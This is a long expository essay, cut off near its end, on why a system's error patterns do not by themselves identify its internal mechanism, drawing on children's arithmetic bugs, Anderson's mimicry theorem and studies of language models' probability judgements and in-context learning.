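# Why a neural network's errors do not by themselves reveal its mechanism

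## What an error signature is and what is inferred from it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output, so researchers have to work them out afterwards, often starting with the network's mistakes.

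A simpler device, an adding machine with its cover screwed shut, shows how the reasoning works. The machine correctly gives 68 for 23 + 45, but it gives 62 instead of 72 for 27 + 45, and 515 instead of 625 for 358 + 267. Every sum it gets wrong has a column that adds up to ten or more, and every wrong answer is too low by exactly the value of the missing carries. Most people who read a page of these answers will conclude that the machine adds column by column and drops the carries.

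An error signature is the systematic pattern in a system's mistakes: which inputs it fails on, in which direction, how often and how variably. A mechanism is the system's internal parts and the causal steps by which they turn an input into an output. Someone who sees a machine's wrong sums and concludes that it "adds by columns, drops carries" has inferred a mechanism from an error signature. Until somebody tests it, that is only a candidate mechanism, an algorithm proposed to explain how the machine does the task.

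A system can be described by the function it computes, the algorithm that computes it and the parts that carry out the algorithm. The function is the pairing of inputs with outputs, including wrong outputs. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr drew a similar distinction between three levels of analysis: computational (what problem the system solves), algorithmic (what representations and steps it uses) and implementational (what physical parts it uses). A cash register illustrates the levels (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). At the computational level it adds. At the algorithmic level it might use decimal numerals, start with the least significant digits and carry when a column reaches ten, or it might work in binary. At the implementational level it could be made of gears or silicon. An error signature consists only of inputs and outputs, so it belongs to the function, but people want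 to use it to draw conclusions about the algorithm or the parts.

### The argument from errors to mechanism

Written out, the reasoning about the adding machine has three premises:

1. If mechanism M is at work, the machine will show error pattern E.
2. If a rival mechanism is at work, the machine will not show E.
3. The machine shows E.

So M is probably at work.

The first premise is usually easy to check, because one can run M on paper or as a program and look at the answers. The third is a matter of counting. The second is much harder, since it covers rivals that nobody may have thought of yet, and the whole inference rests on it. Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows why. For M and a single rival R,

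P(M | E) / P(R | E) = [P(E | M) / P(E | R)] × [P(M) / P(R)]

where P(M | E) is the probability of M given the errors. If R predicts the errors as well as M does, the first fraction on the right equals one, and the errors leave the odds exactly where they stood before anyone looked. Collecting more errors of the same kind doesn't help.

The adding machine has such a rival. It may work out each carry and lose it on the way to the next column, or it may have no parts for carrying, only a table that gives the last digit of the sum of any two digits. The difference would matter to someone repairing the machine, but both mechanisms give 62 for 27 + 45 and agree on every other sum. A mechanism is identifiable from some data only if no rival would produce the same data, so neither mechanism is identifiable from the answers.

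Errors are usually better evidence of a person's method than correct answers are. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe two ways of adding on paper. One goes from right to left and writes each carry above the next column. The other goes from left to right, writes the carries underneath and adds them in a second pass. Anyone who follows either method correctly gets 72 for 27 + 45, so even a large number of correct answers won't show which method they used. Errors can differ between the methods, since a person who skips the second pass will make errors that the right-to-left method has no obvious way of producing.

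The same thing happens with language models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) discusses a test in which GPT-3, an early large language model, did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories about characters with false beliefs. The score alone is consistent with a model that tracks what the characters believe, but also with one that has absorbed the wording of a famous psychological test. When another researcher made small changes to the stories that left the required inference intact, performance fell sharply. These failures were stronger evidence against belief tracking than the successes had been for it, but they did not reveal what the model was doing instead. Millière and Buckner conclude that, in general, input-output behaviour gives insufficient evidence about mechanism.

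### Bugs in children's arithmetic

This systematic use of errors comes from cognitive science. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) wanted a computer system that could explain why a pupil was making a mistake, not just identify it. They proposed that many wrong answers in arithmetic come from a pupil faithfully following a slightly wrong procedure, and they called the flaw in the procedure a bug. One pupil in the 1977 report wrote 1345 for 328 + 917. He carried the one from the units column correctly but never cleared it, so he added it again in the hundreds.

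In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) required a hypothesised bug to predict both which problems a pupil would miss and the digits of the wrong answers, across an entire test. They distinguished bugs from slips, in which a pupil does something unintentionally. By then the group had analysed several thousand pupils' tests and built a long catalogue of subtraction bugs.

But precise predictions only establish the first premise. The 1977 report describes a pupil, Max, who never borrows when he subtracts. He takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so his answer to 437 − 284 is 253 instead of 153. His teacher wrongly tells him that he borrowed but forgot to take one from the hundreds. Both procedures give 253 only because the tens digits, 8 and 3, differ by five. For 427 − 284, forgetting to reduce the hundreds gives 243, while Max's method gives 263.

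More data of the right kind would have helped with Max. The group also built a game, BUGGY, in which a program imitated a pupil with a bug and teachers posed sums until they thought they had found it. In one session, the program's first example was 17 + 5 = 13. The team posed a few similar sums and decided that whenever a column came to more than nine, the pupil added the carry to the units digit and wrote down the result. In fact, the pupil simply added up all the digits, ignoring columns.

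| Sum | Answer under the team's hypothesis | Answer under the actual bug |
|---|---|---|
| 17 + 5 | 13 | 13 |
| 18 + 6 | 15 | 15 |
| 43 + 79 | 23 | 23 |
| 21 + 39 | 51 | 15 |

The first three sums, two of which the team chose, could not have distinguished between the hypotheses. The program supplied the fourth. Brown and colleagues say teachers often make this mistake, settling on one explanation early and then posing problems that can only confirm it. They recommend holding at least two hypotheses at any time and choosing problems that distinguish between them.

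Different procedures can produce the same errors. Suppose a pupil writes 174 for 38 + 46. He may be adding each column without carrying and then writing the number of carries at the front. Or he may be writing the carried 1 to the left of the 3, so that the next column becomes 13 + 4. The two procedures give the same answer to every addition problem that needs a carry, so a teacher can't tell from those answers which one he is using, and will confuse him by explaining the wrong one.

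There are other reasons for caution about the early work. A theorist can model many bugs by editing a correct procedure, but Brown and VanLehn point out that the theorist chooses the edits, so success partly reflects how expressive the modelling language is. Elsewhere they call their catalogue ad hoc by design, because they had described the bugs in the most open-ended language they could find. Orey and Burton (1992) say in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that diagnostic programs of this type failed to diagnose roughly half of the children they analysed.

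### Errors predicted from the training objective

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied a related idea to large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in Internet text, so they expected it to do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter.

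One of the tasks was to decode a message in which every letter has moved thirteen places along the alphabet. By Bayes' rule, the best decoding is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

where P(output) is how probable the decoded sentence is as a piece of text. Only one sentence could have produced a given coded message. P(input | output) is therefore zero for all the others, and P(output) should make no difference. A trained network, however, is unlikely to have estimated P(input | output) perfectly. Several sentences then stay in the running, and the more probable ones gain an advantage.

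As expected, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a high-probability sentence and 13% when it was a low-probability string of words. Its individual mistakes also tended toward more probable text. For example, it produced "Annabeth" where the hidden sentence contained the odd name "Annathon". This can reasonably be called a bias toward probable text, but only relative to a standard of correct inference, which in this task is the rule of the cipher.

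A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained further to work through a problem in steps before answering. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The length of its hidden reasoning gave a second kind of signature. The model formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of a list of words (100% and 99.9%), but it used far more tokens (the word fragments such models read and write) on the rarer second-letter version. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models, so the percentages describe only older systems.

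Such results support a claim about the pressures that shaped the network, but not about its circuit, the subset of its components that carries out a given task. McCoy and colleagues state that they do not claim the model actually computes the two terms in the formula, and they place their analysis at Marr's computational level. They also give two separate reasons why probable answers should be easier. The model may rely on probability when it is unsure of the answer, or the coded forms of common words may have appeared more often in its training. The gap between 51% and 13% is compatible with either or both. For o1 they again suggest two possible sources, the generation of text and the choice between lines of reasoning. I think "Embers" successfully predicts errors but leaves the mechanism open.

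Other researchers do infer an algorithm from errors. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes models that take in images as well as text and sometimes attach one object's colour to another object's shape. People make the same mistake, known as an illusory conjunction, when they have to take in several objects at once. The models' error rates rise with the potential for confusion between the objects' features. Ku and colleagues infer from this that the models probably build objects out of shared features and process them in parallel. That account predicts the error pattern, but an image encoder that registered colours and shapes well and their positions poorly might produce something similar. Ruling that out would take a test for which the two accounts predict different results.

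### Tools for looking inside a network

Researchers who have a neural network's weights can record and change every internal quantity, which they cannot do with a pupil. Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each token position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a second component processes each position on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The internal values the model computes for a particular input are called activations.

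The least invasive tool is a probe, a small model that researchers train to read some quantity, such as whether a sum needs a carry, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word.

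Researchers have to intervene in the network to find out what it uses. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measure what changes. If the network can no longer add, the component mattered, but the damage alone does not show what it was computing. In activation patching, they replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run and measure what changes.

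Suppose a small transformer adds two-digit numbers correctly, and a researcher hypothesizes that it stores the carry from the units column at one point in the residual stream. She runs the network on 27 + 45, which needs a carry, and saves the activation at that point. She then runs it on 21 + 45, which doesn't need a carry, and replaces the activation there with the saved one before the later layers run. Without the replacement, the answer is 66. If the saved activation supplies the carry and nothing else that affects the answer, the answer should become 76, which is wrong for both sums. If it supplies the whole result of the units column, the last digit will change as well and the answer will be 72. If the answer stays at 66, either the carry is somewhere else or the network has another copy of it.

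This patch is also an interchange intervention, because the researcher chose the two sums so that the candidate mechanism predicts the exact output after the swap. A long run of correct predictions on such pairs is much stronger support for a mechanism than a list of wrong sums, although more than one mechanism may still fit the results.

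## Different algorithms that make the same errors

Whether two mechanisms make the same errors depends on how closely someone compares them. Let M and R be two mechanisms, and let P_M(y | x) be the probability that M gives output y for input x. M and R are observationally equivalent on a set of inputs X if

P_M(y | x) = P_R(y | x) for every output y and every input x in X.

The definition uses probabilities because some systems, including most language models, can give different answers to the same question. A system that always answers a question the same way gives that answer with probability one.

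In the strictest case, X contains every possible input. The adding machine that loses its carries and the one that has no parts for carrying are equivalent in this sense, so nobody can distinguish them by their answers. More often, X contains only the inputs that somebody has tried. The two hypotheses in the BUGGY session were equivalent on 17 + 5, 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, but not on 21 + 39.

Mechanisms can also match on a summary of their errors, such as the error rate in each condition, while giving different wrong answers. Suppose an adding machine adds every carry twice. For 27 + 45 it gives 82, while the machine that drops carries gives 62. Both machines get every sum with a carry wrong and every other sum right, so their error rates would be identical. Two networks with equal accuracy and different circuits may likewise match only on a summary of their errors.

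The data needed to tell two mechanisms apart depends on where their outputs differ. The machine that doubles carries and the one that drops them give different wrong answers, so reading those answers is enough to separate them. Separating the BUGGY hypotheses required a new sum on which their answers differed. If two mechanisms give the same output for every input, only another kind of data can separate them, such as response times or the results of an intervention.

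Let C be the set of candidate mechanisms. A mechanism M is identifiable within C from a given kind of data if no other member of C gives those data the same probabilities. Identifiability therefore depends on both C and the data. For example, if C contains only the two hypotheses in the table, one more sum is enough to identify the BUGGY pupil who adds up all the digits. If C also contains the hypothesis that he does this with small numbers but changes method above a million, he can't be identified without a sum that large.

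### Why more trials do not break a tie

Over n independent trials, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between M and R by n likelihood ratios, one for each trial:

After observing a network's outputs, the odds between two candidate algorithms, M and R, are P(M | data) / P(R | data) = [P(M) / P(R)] × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ, where rᵢ = P_M(yᵢ | xᵢ) / P_R(yᵢ | xᵢ) compares the probabilities that M and R assign to output yᵢ on input xᵢ. If both algorithms assign the same probability to every observed output, including the errors, each ratio is 1 and the data leave the odds unchanged.

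If M and R are equivalent on the inputs tested, every ratio is one, and so is the product of a million of them.

If two algorithms behave even slightly differently, enough trials can distinguish them. Suppose M makes an error on 30% of trials and R on 20%. Each error then multiplies the odds in favour of M by 1.5, and each correct answer multiplies them by 0.875. If 100 trials contain 30 errors, the odds shift toward M by a factor of about 17. A second hundred with the same result brings the factor to about 280.

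The data in the formula are whatever the researcher records. If the researcher records only error rates, the ratio is one for the machines that drop and double their carries, even though a single wrong answer would have shown which machine produced it. When the ratio is one, any preference for M has to come from the prior odds, P(M) / P(R), which reflect reasons from outside the experiment, such as M being simpler or easier for training to produce.

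### Moore's sealed machines

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine's internal workings only by supplying inputs and watching the outputs. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each state produces an output, and a fixed rule determines the next state from the current state and the input.

A lamp with one button that turns it on and off needs only two states. A machine with four states in a ring, showing off, on, off, on, behaves identically however often someone presses the button, and so does a ring of six. Moore considered machines in which some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other. He proved that all such machines with the same behaviour share one smallest version, which is unique apart from the names of its states. Behaviour can therefore reveal at most that smallest version, and can't show whether the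 real machine has extra states.

Moore also proved that no finite experiment can exclude every machine with different behaviour. After a thousand presses, the lamp could still be a machine that jams on the next one. If we know an upper limit on the number of states, a long enough experiment can in principle identify the smallest version of the machine. But the length required can grow extremely fast with the limit, so the result is little help with a system the size of a language model.

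Testing one of Moore's machines changes its state, so using an experiment to answer one question about the starting state can make another impossible to answer. Neural networks mostly avoid this problem because a researcher can start a network with fixed weights afresh for every prompt.

### Anderson's theorem about representations

Moore's spare states are a fairly minor difference. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, showed that mechanisms with entirely different internal representations can also behave identically. Psychologists at the time disagreed about what people have in their heads when they imagine a scene. Some thought it was something like a picture, and others thought it was a set of propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false.

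Anderson divides a theory into three processes. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal representation. A transformation, T, turns one representation into another. Decoding, D, turns the final representation into a response. The response to S is therefore D(T(E(S))).

Now suppose that a function f translates every representation in this theory into a different one in a rival theory. The translation must be one-to-one, and there must be a way to compute its reverse, f⁻¹. The rival's processes can then be

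- E* = encode with E, then translate with f
- T* = translate back with f⁻¹, apply T, then translate with f
- D* = translate back with f⁻¹, then apply D.

In a run of the rival theory, every f meets an f⁻¹ and cancels:

D*(T*(E*(S))) = D(f⁻¹(f(T(f⁻¹(f(E(S))))))) = D(T(E(S))).

The two theories give the same response to every stimulus, including the same wrong responses. The rival can also reproduce response times, because its series of internal steps matches the original's. This requires Anderson to assume that the rival can complete each translated step in the time the original step took.

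Anderson's example is an experiment in which people saw a letter at an angle and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. On the picture account, the person represents the letter as a grid of filled and empty cells and rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. On the propositional account, the person represents the letter as a list of line segments with their lengths and angles, and changes the number for the letter's orientation in equally small steps. Both accounts predict that people take longer to decide when the letter is further from upright. Anderson considers changing a number slowly no more arbitrary than rotating a grid slowly.

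The theorem applies to the adding machine too. Its errors test a representation together with the processes that use it, so they can't show on their own that the machine stores numbers as decimal digits. They do rule out a binary machine that drops its binary carries, which would give 54 for 27 + 45 instead of 62. But a binary machine that converts its numbers to decimal, drops the decimal carries and converts the result back would give the same answers as a decimal machine. Hardly anyone would believe in such a machine, because it is contrived, but the errors don't rule it out.

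Anderson states two limits of the proof. It covers only rivals that preserve the distinctions the original theory makes. For example, a theory that recorded a letter's name but not its orientation could not distinguish normal letters from mirror images, whatever processes it used. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the rival will be simple. T* always exists in its roundabout form, and sometimes a more direct version exists too, as with the orientation number.

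### The replies to Anderson

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, accepts that Anderson proved a theorem but denies that it supports Anderson's conclusions. Among other things, he disputes the idea that an invertible function links the corresponding states of rival theories. This objection is reasonable, since the theorem guarantees that one theory can mimic another only if such a function exists. He also denies that a propositional model deserves equal credibility just because it can account for the data, and he maintains that differences in representation can produce qualitative differences in performance.

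Zenon Pylyshyn was a leading critic of the picture account, but he rejected Anderson's argument in 1979 and returned to it in a later talk. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, calls two theories weakly equivalent if their mechanisms produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Strong equivalence also requires the same cognitive steps. He thinks psychologists often have evidence about these steps, because they interpret some behaviour as a sign of how much processing took place. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a philosophical paper on this problem, reports that Pylyshyn called this "relative complexity evidence" and considered it the main kind available.

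Pylyshyn imagines two theories that predict the same responses at the same times. One takes the time from an equation, while the other ties it to the number of operations the system performs. He says any psychologist would prefer the second. That seems right, but both theories predict the recorded times equally well, so the preference belongs in the prior odds. His argument shows that people can have good grounds for choosing between weakly equivalent theories even when the response times favour neither.

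His stronger point is that a claim about what happens inside a system can be true or false even if nobody yet knows how to test it, and someone may invent the test later. Anderson allowed for this by making an exception for decisive physiological data, though he thought such data were unlikely to arrive for the brain. Anderson also wanted psychologists to keep building models. A model makes the same predictions as some rivals but different predictions from many others, and an experiment that refutes it also refutes every model that makes the same predictions.

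### Serial and parallel processing

In the 1970s, the psychologist James Townsend studied a narrower case that shows exactly what one mechanism has to do to imitate another. A system has to process two items, A and B. A parallel system works on both at once, and a serial system finishes one before it starts the other. Finishing times do not necessarily tell the two systems apart.

Suppose the parallel system's finishing times for items A and B are independent and exponential, so an item's chance of finishing in the next instant does not depend on how long it has already been processed. If A finishes at a rate of 6 per second and B at 4 per second, the first finish occurs at a combined rate of 10 per second, or after 0.1 seconds on average. A finishes first with probability 0.6. The remaining item then continues at its own rate, as though it had just begun.

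A serial system can copy all of this. It starts with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time, and it processes the first item at a rate of 10 per second. It processes the second item more slowly, at 4 per second if that item is B and 6 per second if it is A. Both systems then finish A first equally often, and their finishing times have the same distribution. If they are interrupted and have to guess about unfinished items, they will make the same errors equally often at every deadline.

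This imitation depends on the exponential distribution and on a serial system that can change speed. It also doesn't work for every serial system. In the parallel race, knowing which item finished first doesn't help predict how long it took, so this parallel system could not copy a serial system that takes longer over its first item when it starts with A than when it starts with B. By 1990 Townsend was arguing that well-chosen experiments could and should distinguish serial from parallel processing. The case is still a reason to be careful with claims such as the one by Ku and colleagues, who treat confusions between coloured shapes as evidence of parallel processing in image models.

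### Two explanations of incoherent probability judgements

People's probability estimates for related events often break the rules of probability. In 2014 Costello and Watts explained this with a noise model, and in 2020 Zhu, Sanborn and Chater proposed a Bayesian sampler instead. In both accounts, a person estimating the chance of rain first recalls or imagines N days and counts the rainy ones. Let p be the underlying probability that any one of these days is rainy.

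In the noise model, the person sometimes misreads a day. With probability d, a rainy day counts as dry or a dry day as rainy. The chance that a day counts as rainy is therefore

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

and since the person reports the fraction of days counted as rainy, this is also the average judgement.

In the Bayesian sampler, the person reads every day correctly but does not trust a small sample. They combine it with a prior belief that is symmetric around one half. The effect is the same as adding β imaginary rainy days and β imaginary dry ones. If x of the N days were rainy, the person reports (x + β)/(N + 2β), and the average judgement is

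(Np + β)/(N + 2β).

If N = 8, β = 1 and d = 0.1, both formulas become 0.8p + 0.1, so an underlying probability of 0.9 produces an average judgement of 0.82. The two averages agree for every p whenever d = β/(N + 2β). An experimenter who records only average judgements therefore can't tell whether a person misreads evidence or reads it perfectly and then hedges.

The spread of repeated judgements does differ. Call the noise model's average judgement q. The person reports the fraction of N independent readings that came out as rainy, so the variance is q(1 − q)/N. Putting in q = (1 − 2d)p + d and multiplying out gives

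variance (noise model) = [(1 − 2d)² p(1 − p) + d(1 − d)] / N.

In the sampler only x varies, and its variance is Np(1 − p). Dividing x by N + 2β divides the variance by the square of that number:

variance (sampler) = Np(1 − p)/(N + 2β)².

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) gives the same mean and variance for the sampler. With the numbers above and eight samples in each model, the sampler's variance is 0.08p(1 − p), and the noise model's is higher by 0.01125.

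| Underlying probability p | Average judgement, both models | Variance, sampler | Variance, noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.02000 | 0.03125 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.00720 | 0.01845 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.01125 |

The two models match only in their average estimate, and the difference between them is clearest at p = 1. The sampler always draws eight rainy days out of eight, so its estimate is always 9/10. The noise model reads all eight correctly about 43% of the time, which gives an estimate of 1, and otherwise its estimate is 7/8 or less. Changing the number of samples in the noise model won't remove this difference, because the variance of its estimate at p = 1 stays above zero for any finite number.

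A defender of the sampler could add the assumption that people are a little careless when they report their answers. Reporting noise with a variance of 0.01125 would make the two variances equal at every p. The experimenter would then have to look at the full distribution of answers, for instance how many were exactly 1. The more assumptions of this kind can be added to each account, the finer the measurement has to be.

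### Incoherent judgements in language models

Zhu and Griffiths looked for the same signature in four older language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England in 2025 and half about politics and society, and asked the models for the probability of each event and of combinations such as "A and B" or "A or B". The models had to reply with only a number. To measure how much the answers varied, the researchers asked each question five times, sampling each answer at random from the model's output probabilities.

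They then combined the answers into sums that ought to equal zero. One of them is

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

If the true values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, this comes to zero. A person following either account above, with the same parameters, will on average report 0.5, 0.26 and 0.66. The sum will then be 0.1, because each judgement includes an extra 0.1 and the sum has one more positive term than negative. A sum with equal numbers of positive and negative terms should therefore come to zero on average, and one with two extra positive terms should come to 0.2. The test that Ku and colleagues suggest, whether P(A) + P(not A) equals one, would not detect the distortions, because in both accounts they cancel and the average total is exactly one.

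As in people, the language models' deviations were larger for sums with more surplus positive terms. The variance of repeated answers was highest when their average was near one half and lower toward zero and one. Larger models were more coherent and less variable than smaller ones from the same family, but no model was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that these results do not qualitatively separate the sampler from the noise model. The sums depend only on average judgements, so they can't separate the two. The pattern of deviations doesn't even require sampling. Zhu and Griffiths note that someone who answered 0.5 to every question would show the same pattern, with larger deviations.

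Both accounts also predict an inverted U, so that shape cannot distinguish them. If m is the average judgement, the noise model gives a variance of m(1 − m)/N. The sampler, with the same N, gives that amount minus a constant, so its curve reaches zero at averages of 0.1 and 0.9 in the example instead of at 0 and 1. The points where the curve reaches zero are therefore more informative than its general shape. Zhu and Griffiths report that the curves of larger models lie lower and further out, which on the sampler account means more samples and a weaker prior. But five answers give only a rough estimate of a variance, and a model that rounds every estimate to 0.8 will also show no variance there because of the rounding, which is not part of either account.

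Zhu and Griffiths prefer the sampler on theoretical grounds. If the order of the observations doesn't matter, de Finetti's theorem lets them express a language model's next-token prediction as Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity, here the probability of the event. They grant that this condition may not strictly hold for the tokens in a text. They also have to assume that the model accurately reports the hidden probability.

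This is a weak basis for choosing between mechanisms, because the theorem describes the function from a prompt to a prediction, and many algorithms can compute the same function. The derivation also treats the answer as the most probable one, so it does not explain why repeated answers vary. In the experiment, they varied because the software drew them at random from probabilities the network had already computed. The answers do not show that the network itself drew N samples, misread them or combined them with a prior.

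More recent models have done better on a related test. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models against the law of total probability. Under this law, the probability of an outcome equals the weighted average of its probabilities under each possible value of a hidden variable, with each weight being the probability of that value. The study separated variation caused by rewording a question from incoherence that persisted across wordings. Two models were coherent to within about two percentage points on average. Three had persistent incoherence that differed from item to item, and models that reasoned at greater length were not more coherent.

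It separates noise from persistent error, which improves on a simple average, but it does not test the noise model against the sampler. Suppose a hidden condition has probability 0.9, and the outcome has probability 0.9 if the condition holds and 0.1 if it doesn't. The outcome's overall probability is then 0.82. With the parameters used above, both accounts predict an average direct judgement of 0.756. If the separate judgements are independent, both also predict an average of 0.705 when those judgements are combined. The two accounts therefore predict the same violation of the law of total probability, about five percentage points.

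## Learning from examples in the prompt: Bayesian inference or gradient descent

A language model can often do a new task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they disagree about how it works. Some think the model performs Bayesian inference on the examples. Others think it runs gradient descent on them while it processes the prompt. Gradient descent is the procedure that normally trains a network, by repeatedly changing its weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

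Much of the evidence comes from small transformers trained to do regression. Each prompt contains pairs of numbers, x and y, followed by an x whose y the network has to predict. A hidden set of weights links y to x, and researchers draw new ones for every prompt, so the network has to work them out from the examples. Researchers like this task because they can calculate the best possible prediction. The trained networks' predictions come very close to it, and so do those of several different algorithms.

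### A regression with one weight

Suppose that y = wx plus noise, where the noise has variance 1 and the hidden weight w comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The Bayesian estimate of w is its average value given the examples:

w = Σxy / (Σx² + 1)

where the sums run over the examples in the prompt. The 1 represents the prior belief that w is near zero, and it matters less as examples accumulate.

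Ridge regression gives this formula without using probability. It chooses the w that minimises Σ(y − wx)² + λw², where λ sets the penalty on large weights, which gives w = Σxy/(Σx² + λ). With λ = 1 the two formulas are identical. The same holds with many weights if the prior and the noise are both normal and λ equals the noise variance divided by the prior variance. The Bayesian and ridge accounts then predict the same output for every possible prompt, so no regression error can be evidence for one over the other.

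Gradient descent starts from w = 0 and moves against the slope of ½Σ(y − wx)². The slope at zero is −Σxy, so a single step with learning rate η gives

w = ηΣxy.

If every test prompt has Σx² = 2 and η is 1/3, the gradient descent estimate exactly equals the Bayesian estimate, so the two methods make the same errors. But on a prompt with Σx² = 5, the Bayesian estimate is Σxy/6, while gradient descent still gives Σxy/3, which is twice as large. The methods matched only because of the choice of prompts. This can happen unintentionally. If each prompt had 1,000 examples with x drawn from a standard normal distribution, Σx² would usually fall within about 5% of 1,000, and gradient descent with one fixed learning rate could closely match the Bayesian estimate on nearly all of them.

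More steps can remove even that difference if gradient descent also takes the ridge penalty into account. Each step then adds η(Σxy − (Σx² + 1)w) to the estimate w. With Σx² = 5 and η = 0.1, each step leaves 40% of the previous distance to the Bayesian estimate, so five steps bring w within about 1% of it. With a badly chosen learning rate, w never converges. At η = 1/3, for example, it alternates between Σxy/3 and zero.

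A faster method, a version of Newton's, builds up the reciprocal of a = Σx² + 1 by repeatedly replacing a guess m with 2m − am², and then multiplies by Σxy. Each repetition squares the remaining relative error. Researchers call this a second-order method because it uses the curvature of the error (how quickly its slope changes) as well as the slope. Starting from m = 0.1 in the same example:

| Distance still to go | Gradient descent steps | Newton iterations |
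|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 0 |
| 16% | 2 | 1 |
| 2.6% | 4 | 2 |
| 0.07% | 8 | 3 |

Here k Newton iterations give exactly the same estimate as 2ᵏ steps of gradient descent, so someone who sees only the final prediction can't tell which method produced it.

### Matching the best prediction

Xie and colleagues proposed an influential Bayesian account in 2021. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) summarises it as the view that the model maps the examples to a task it learned about during pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. This is mainly a claim about which function the model computes, not the steps it uses to compute it.

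In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) studied both the function a transformer learns from the examples in its prompt and the steps it takes to do so. They proved that some weights make a transformer perform a step of gradient descent, and that others make it update a ridge regression solution with one new example. The proofs do not show that training will find such weights.

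They then trained a 16-layer transformer on regressions with eight inputs. On prompts without noise, its predictions nearly matched those of ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression with no penalty. With fewer than eight examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the network's predictions matched those of the set with the smallest overall size. As the noise goes to zero, the Bayesian estimate approaches that same set. When the researchers added noise and varied its size and the spread of the hidden weights, the ridge penalty that best fit the network's predictions was always the one given by Bayes' rule.

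This is strong evidence about the function the network computes, and Akyürek and colleagues place it at Marr's computational level, but it does not establish the steps the network uses. On prompts without noise, where least squares is optimal, shallower networks departed from the optimum. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close, and networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression. Networks with eight or more layers matched least squares. The shallow networks' errors rule out exact Bayesian inference, but these networks could still be approximating it with limited capacity.

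The errors also don't establish that the middle group performs ridge regression. In the one-weight case with Σx² = 5, a ridge penalty of 5 and one step of gradient descent at η = 0.1 both give Σxy/10. The gradient-descent alternatives that Akyürek and colleagues list took one step or made one pass through the examples, so several steps, each using all the examples, remained a possible explanation.

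They also trained probes on a network for four-input problems. The probes could recover the many-weight version of Σxy from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. That order fits an algorithm that computes Σxy first, but all the methods above use Σxy and can end at or near the least-squares weights. Finding these two quantities therefore doesn't favour any one method over the others.

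### A single layer and rescaled inputs

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, made a claim about the steps and compared it with trained weights. They used a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the operation that normally turns attention scores into proportions. They worked out weights that make this layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent, then trained a layer on regressions with ten inputs and ten examples. Apart from rescalings that make no difference to the output, the trained weights matched the constructed ones. Layers with a blend of the two sets of weights also had the same error.

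The match held when the researchers used inputs on a different scale from those in training. Rescaling the inputs distinguishes the two methods in the one-weight example because it changes Σx². Doubling every x in a prompt with Σx² = 2 raises the sum to 8, so the Bayesian estimate becomes Σxy/9 while the fixed step still gives Σxy/3. A network that still matches the fixed step is not performing exact Bayesian inference with the original prior and noise.

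Gradient descent describes the layer's steps better than Bayesian inference does, because a single linear layer can only multiply and add. It can't divide by Σx² + 1, as Bayesian inference would. A fixed rate that suits typical prompts is a sensible substitute for that division, which may well explain why training produced the rate it did. In that sense, the layer could still be described as doing Bayesian inference with limited capacity.

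The same restriction makes the result less informative about larger networks, since such a simple layer could implement few other algorithms. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings on linear attention to explain only part of a complex process. They also report that deeper networks improve on plain gradient descent by correcting for curvature, which makes the distinction between gradient descent and second-order methods less clear.

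### Estimates from successive layers

If a deep transformer runs an iterative algorithm, its estimate should improve from layer to layer at the rate that algorithm predicts. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, using a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 inputs and up to 40 examples. They froze the network and, for each layer, trained a new readout, which is a linear formula that turns activations into a prediction. They then looked for the number of steps of each algorithm that gave errors closest to that layer's errors.

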